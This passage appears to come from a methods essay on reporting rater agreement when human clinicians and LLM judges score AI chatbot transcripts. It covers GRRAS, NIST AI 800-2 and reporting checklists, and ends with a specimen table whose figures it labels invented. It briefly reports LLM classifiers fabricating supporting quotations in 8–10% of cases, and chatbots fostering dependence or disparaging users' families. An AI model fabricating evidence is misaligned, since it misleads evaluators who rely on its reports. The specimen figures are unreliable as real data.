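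Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, ran the test separately for each of 103 criteria for marking students' answers. Language models passed on 90 of them. A pooled result would not show which 13 criteria still needed human markers. Baumartz and colleagues tried 523 combinations of model and prompt, so the best one may have succeeded partly by luck unless it also does well on new answers. In the study by Nagl and colleagues, two of the six judges met the test's standard on solutions written by people.

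A judge can pass the test and still be useless for safety. Suppose three clinicians score 100 transcripts, 15 of them harmful. All three flag those 15, and each also flags ten harmless transcripts that the other two pass. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the other two clinicians less than the omitted clinician does on the 15 harmful transcripts, more on the ten that only the omitted clinician flagged, and equally well on the remaining 75. The judge is therefore only five percentage points behind. With an allowance of 20 points, it succeeds against all three clinicians despite missing every harmful transcript. Its kappa with the majority vote is 0.

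Evaluators should report the judge's errors on severe cases separately, as counts. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, the judge in the early trial never used the worst rating, although clinicians gave it 7% of the time. This failure would barely lower the average agreement across all ratings, because the judge could still match the clinicians on most other ratings.

Reports should also give a judge's consistency over repeated runs separately from its agreement with people. Caban found four papers that applied agreement coefficients meant for separate raters to repeated runs of one model.

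If a judge has to quote evidence for its scores, evaluators should check that the quotations are real. Caban had three language models classify the same 55 papers and quote a sentence to support each answer. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper being classified.

### Existing guidelines

Health researchers have had the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) since 2011. According to *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, most of the 15 GRRAS items concern a study's methods and the interpretation of its results, including who the raters were and how the researchers selected raters and cases. The paper warns that a test set containing only high-quality cases can be biased. An AI evaluation that used only short, clear conversations could have the same problem.

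*Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* recommends deciding before collecting scores whether the study will measure reliability or only agreement, which *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines as how close the scores are to identical. Researchers should also decide beforehand whether to compare raters with each other or with their own earlier scores, which raters the results should apply to, what might explain differences between raters, and how to analyse the data.

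GRRAS predates model judges. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that studies using model judges report the exact model version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings, how much of the text the model saw, and how the researchers checked its answers.

Mei and colleagues have a newer checklist of 20 items for human evaluations of generated text. It covers the instructions to raters, their recruitment and pay, the number of items, agreement, and how the researchers resolved differences. They expect about 15 or 16 items to apply to most studies, but more than half of the papers they read reported seven or fewer. To show that the essentials take up little space, they include a sample paragraph based on their own study. It gives a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 for their multiple-choice questions, but their methods section gives 0.46 to 0.52. Publishing the paired scores would let readers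 check which is right.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on evaluating language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators analyse uncertainty, qualify claims, and consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. None of the recommendations Princeton discusses concerns agreement between human raters, which is understandable because the guidance covers automated scoring. But with transcripts and item-level results, outsiders could have their own raters score the same material. Princeton also wants NIST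 to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how failures are distributed by severity.

Publishing a checklist may not change much on its own. In 2022 the main language-technology conferences introduced one that covers human ratings. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting did not immediately improve much, and that the gradual improvement already under way slowed down. They don't conclude that the checklist failed, since it may have formalised habits that were already spreading. A standard table might work better than a checklist, because readers can see from an empty cell what wasn't reported.

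### A specimen report for the support chatbot

All the figures in this example are invented. Fifty simulated users each had two conversations with chatbot X and two with chatbot Y, which gave 200 transcripts. Two clinicians from a hospital with no ties to either developer scored the transcripts independently after a day of training. Neither had helped write the rubric. The table gives their scores before any discussion. The intervals come from resampling the simulated users, with each user's four conversations kept together.

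| | Gives a crisis number | Does not run down friends or family | Does not foster dependence | Has a suitably warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to catch | Leaving a suicidal user without help | Turning the user against other people | Encouraging the user to rely on the chatbot in place of people | Cold replies that drive distressed users away |
| Transcripts both clinicians scored | 80; both marked 116 "not applicable" and they split on 4 | 200 | 200 | 60, in a pilot study |
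| Both fail | 14 | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| Only clinician 1 fails | 1 | 2 | 34 | 11 |
| Only clinician 2 fails | 3 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Both pass | 62 | 187 | 130 | 38 |
| Kappa (95% interval) | 0.84 (0.67 to 0.96) | 0.75 (0.45 to 0.93) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.56) | 0.04 (−0.31 to 0.42) |
| Positive agreement | 88% | 76% | 51% | 24% |
| Same event cited when both fail | Does not apply to an omission | 7 of 8 | 11 of 24 | Not recorded |
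| Chatbot X: failures by clinicians 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 of 40 | 3 and 3 of 100 | 15 and 14 of 100 | 8 and 4 of 30 |
| Chatbot Y: failures by clinicians 1 and 2 | 10 and 11 of 40 | 7 and 8 of 100 | 43 and 22 of 100 | 6 and 7 of 30 |
| Kappa for chatbots X and Y | 0.89 and 0.81 | 0.66 and 0.78 | 0.31 and 0.37 | Too few transcripts |
| Model judge also fails, when both clinicians fail | 13 of 14 | 5 of 8 | 15 of 24 | Not tested |
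| Treatment | Scored | Scored, with human review of every flag | Left out of the total; each clinician's result published | Dropped; no other criterion covers it |

Both clinicians failed chatbot Y more often than chatbot X for fostering dependence, but Y's failure rate was 43% by clinician 1's scores and 22% by clinician 2's. By clinician 2's scores alone, the difference between the chatbots could be due to chance. The clinicians also cited the same event in fewer than half of the transcripts that both failed, so a developer trying to fix the problem would need to read their citations as well as their scores. The judge missed three of the eight transcripts in which both clinicians saw the chatbot disparage the user's friends or family, so it could not replace the clinicians on that criterion.
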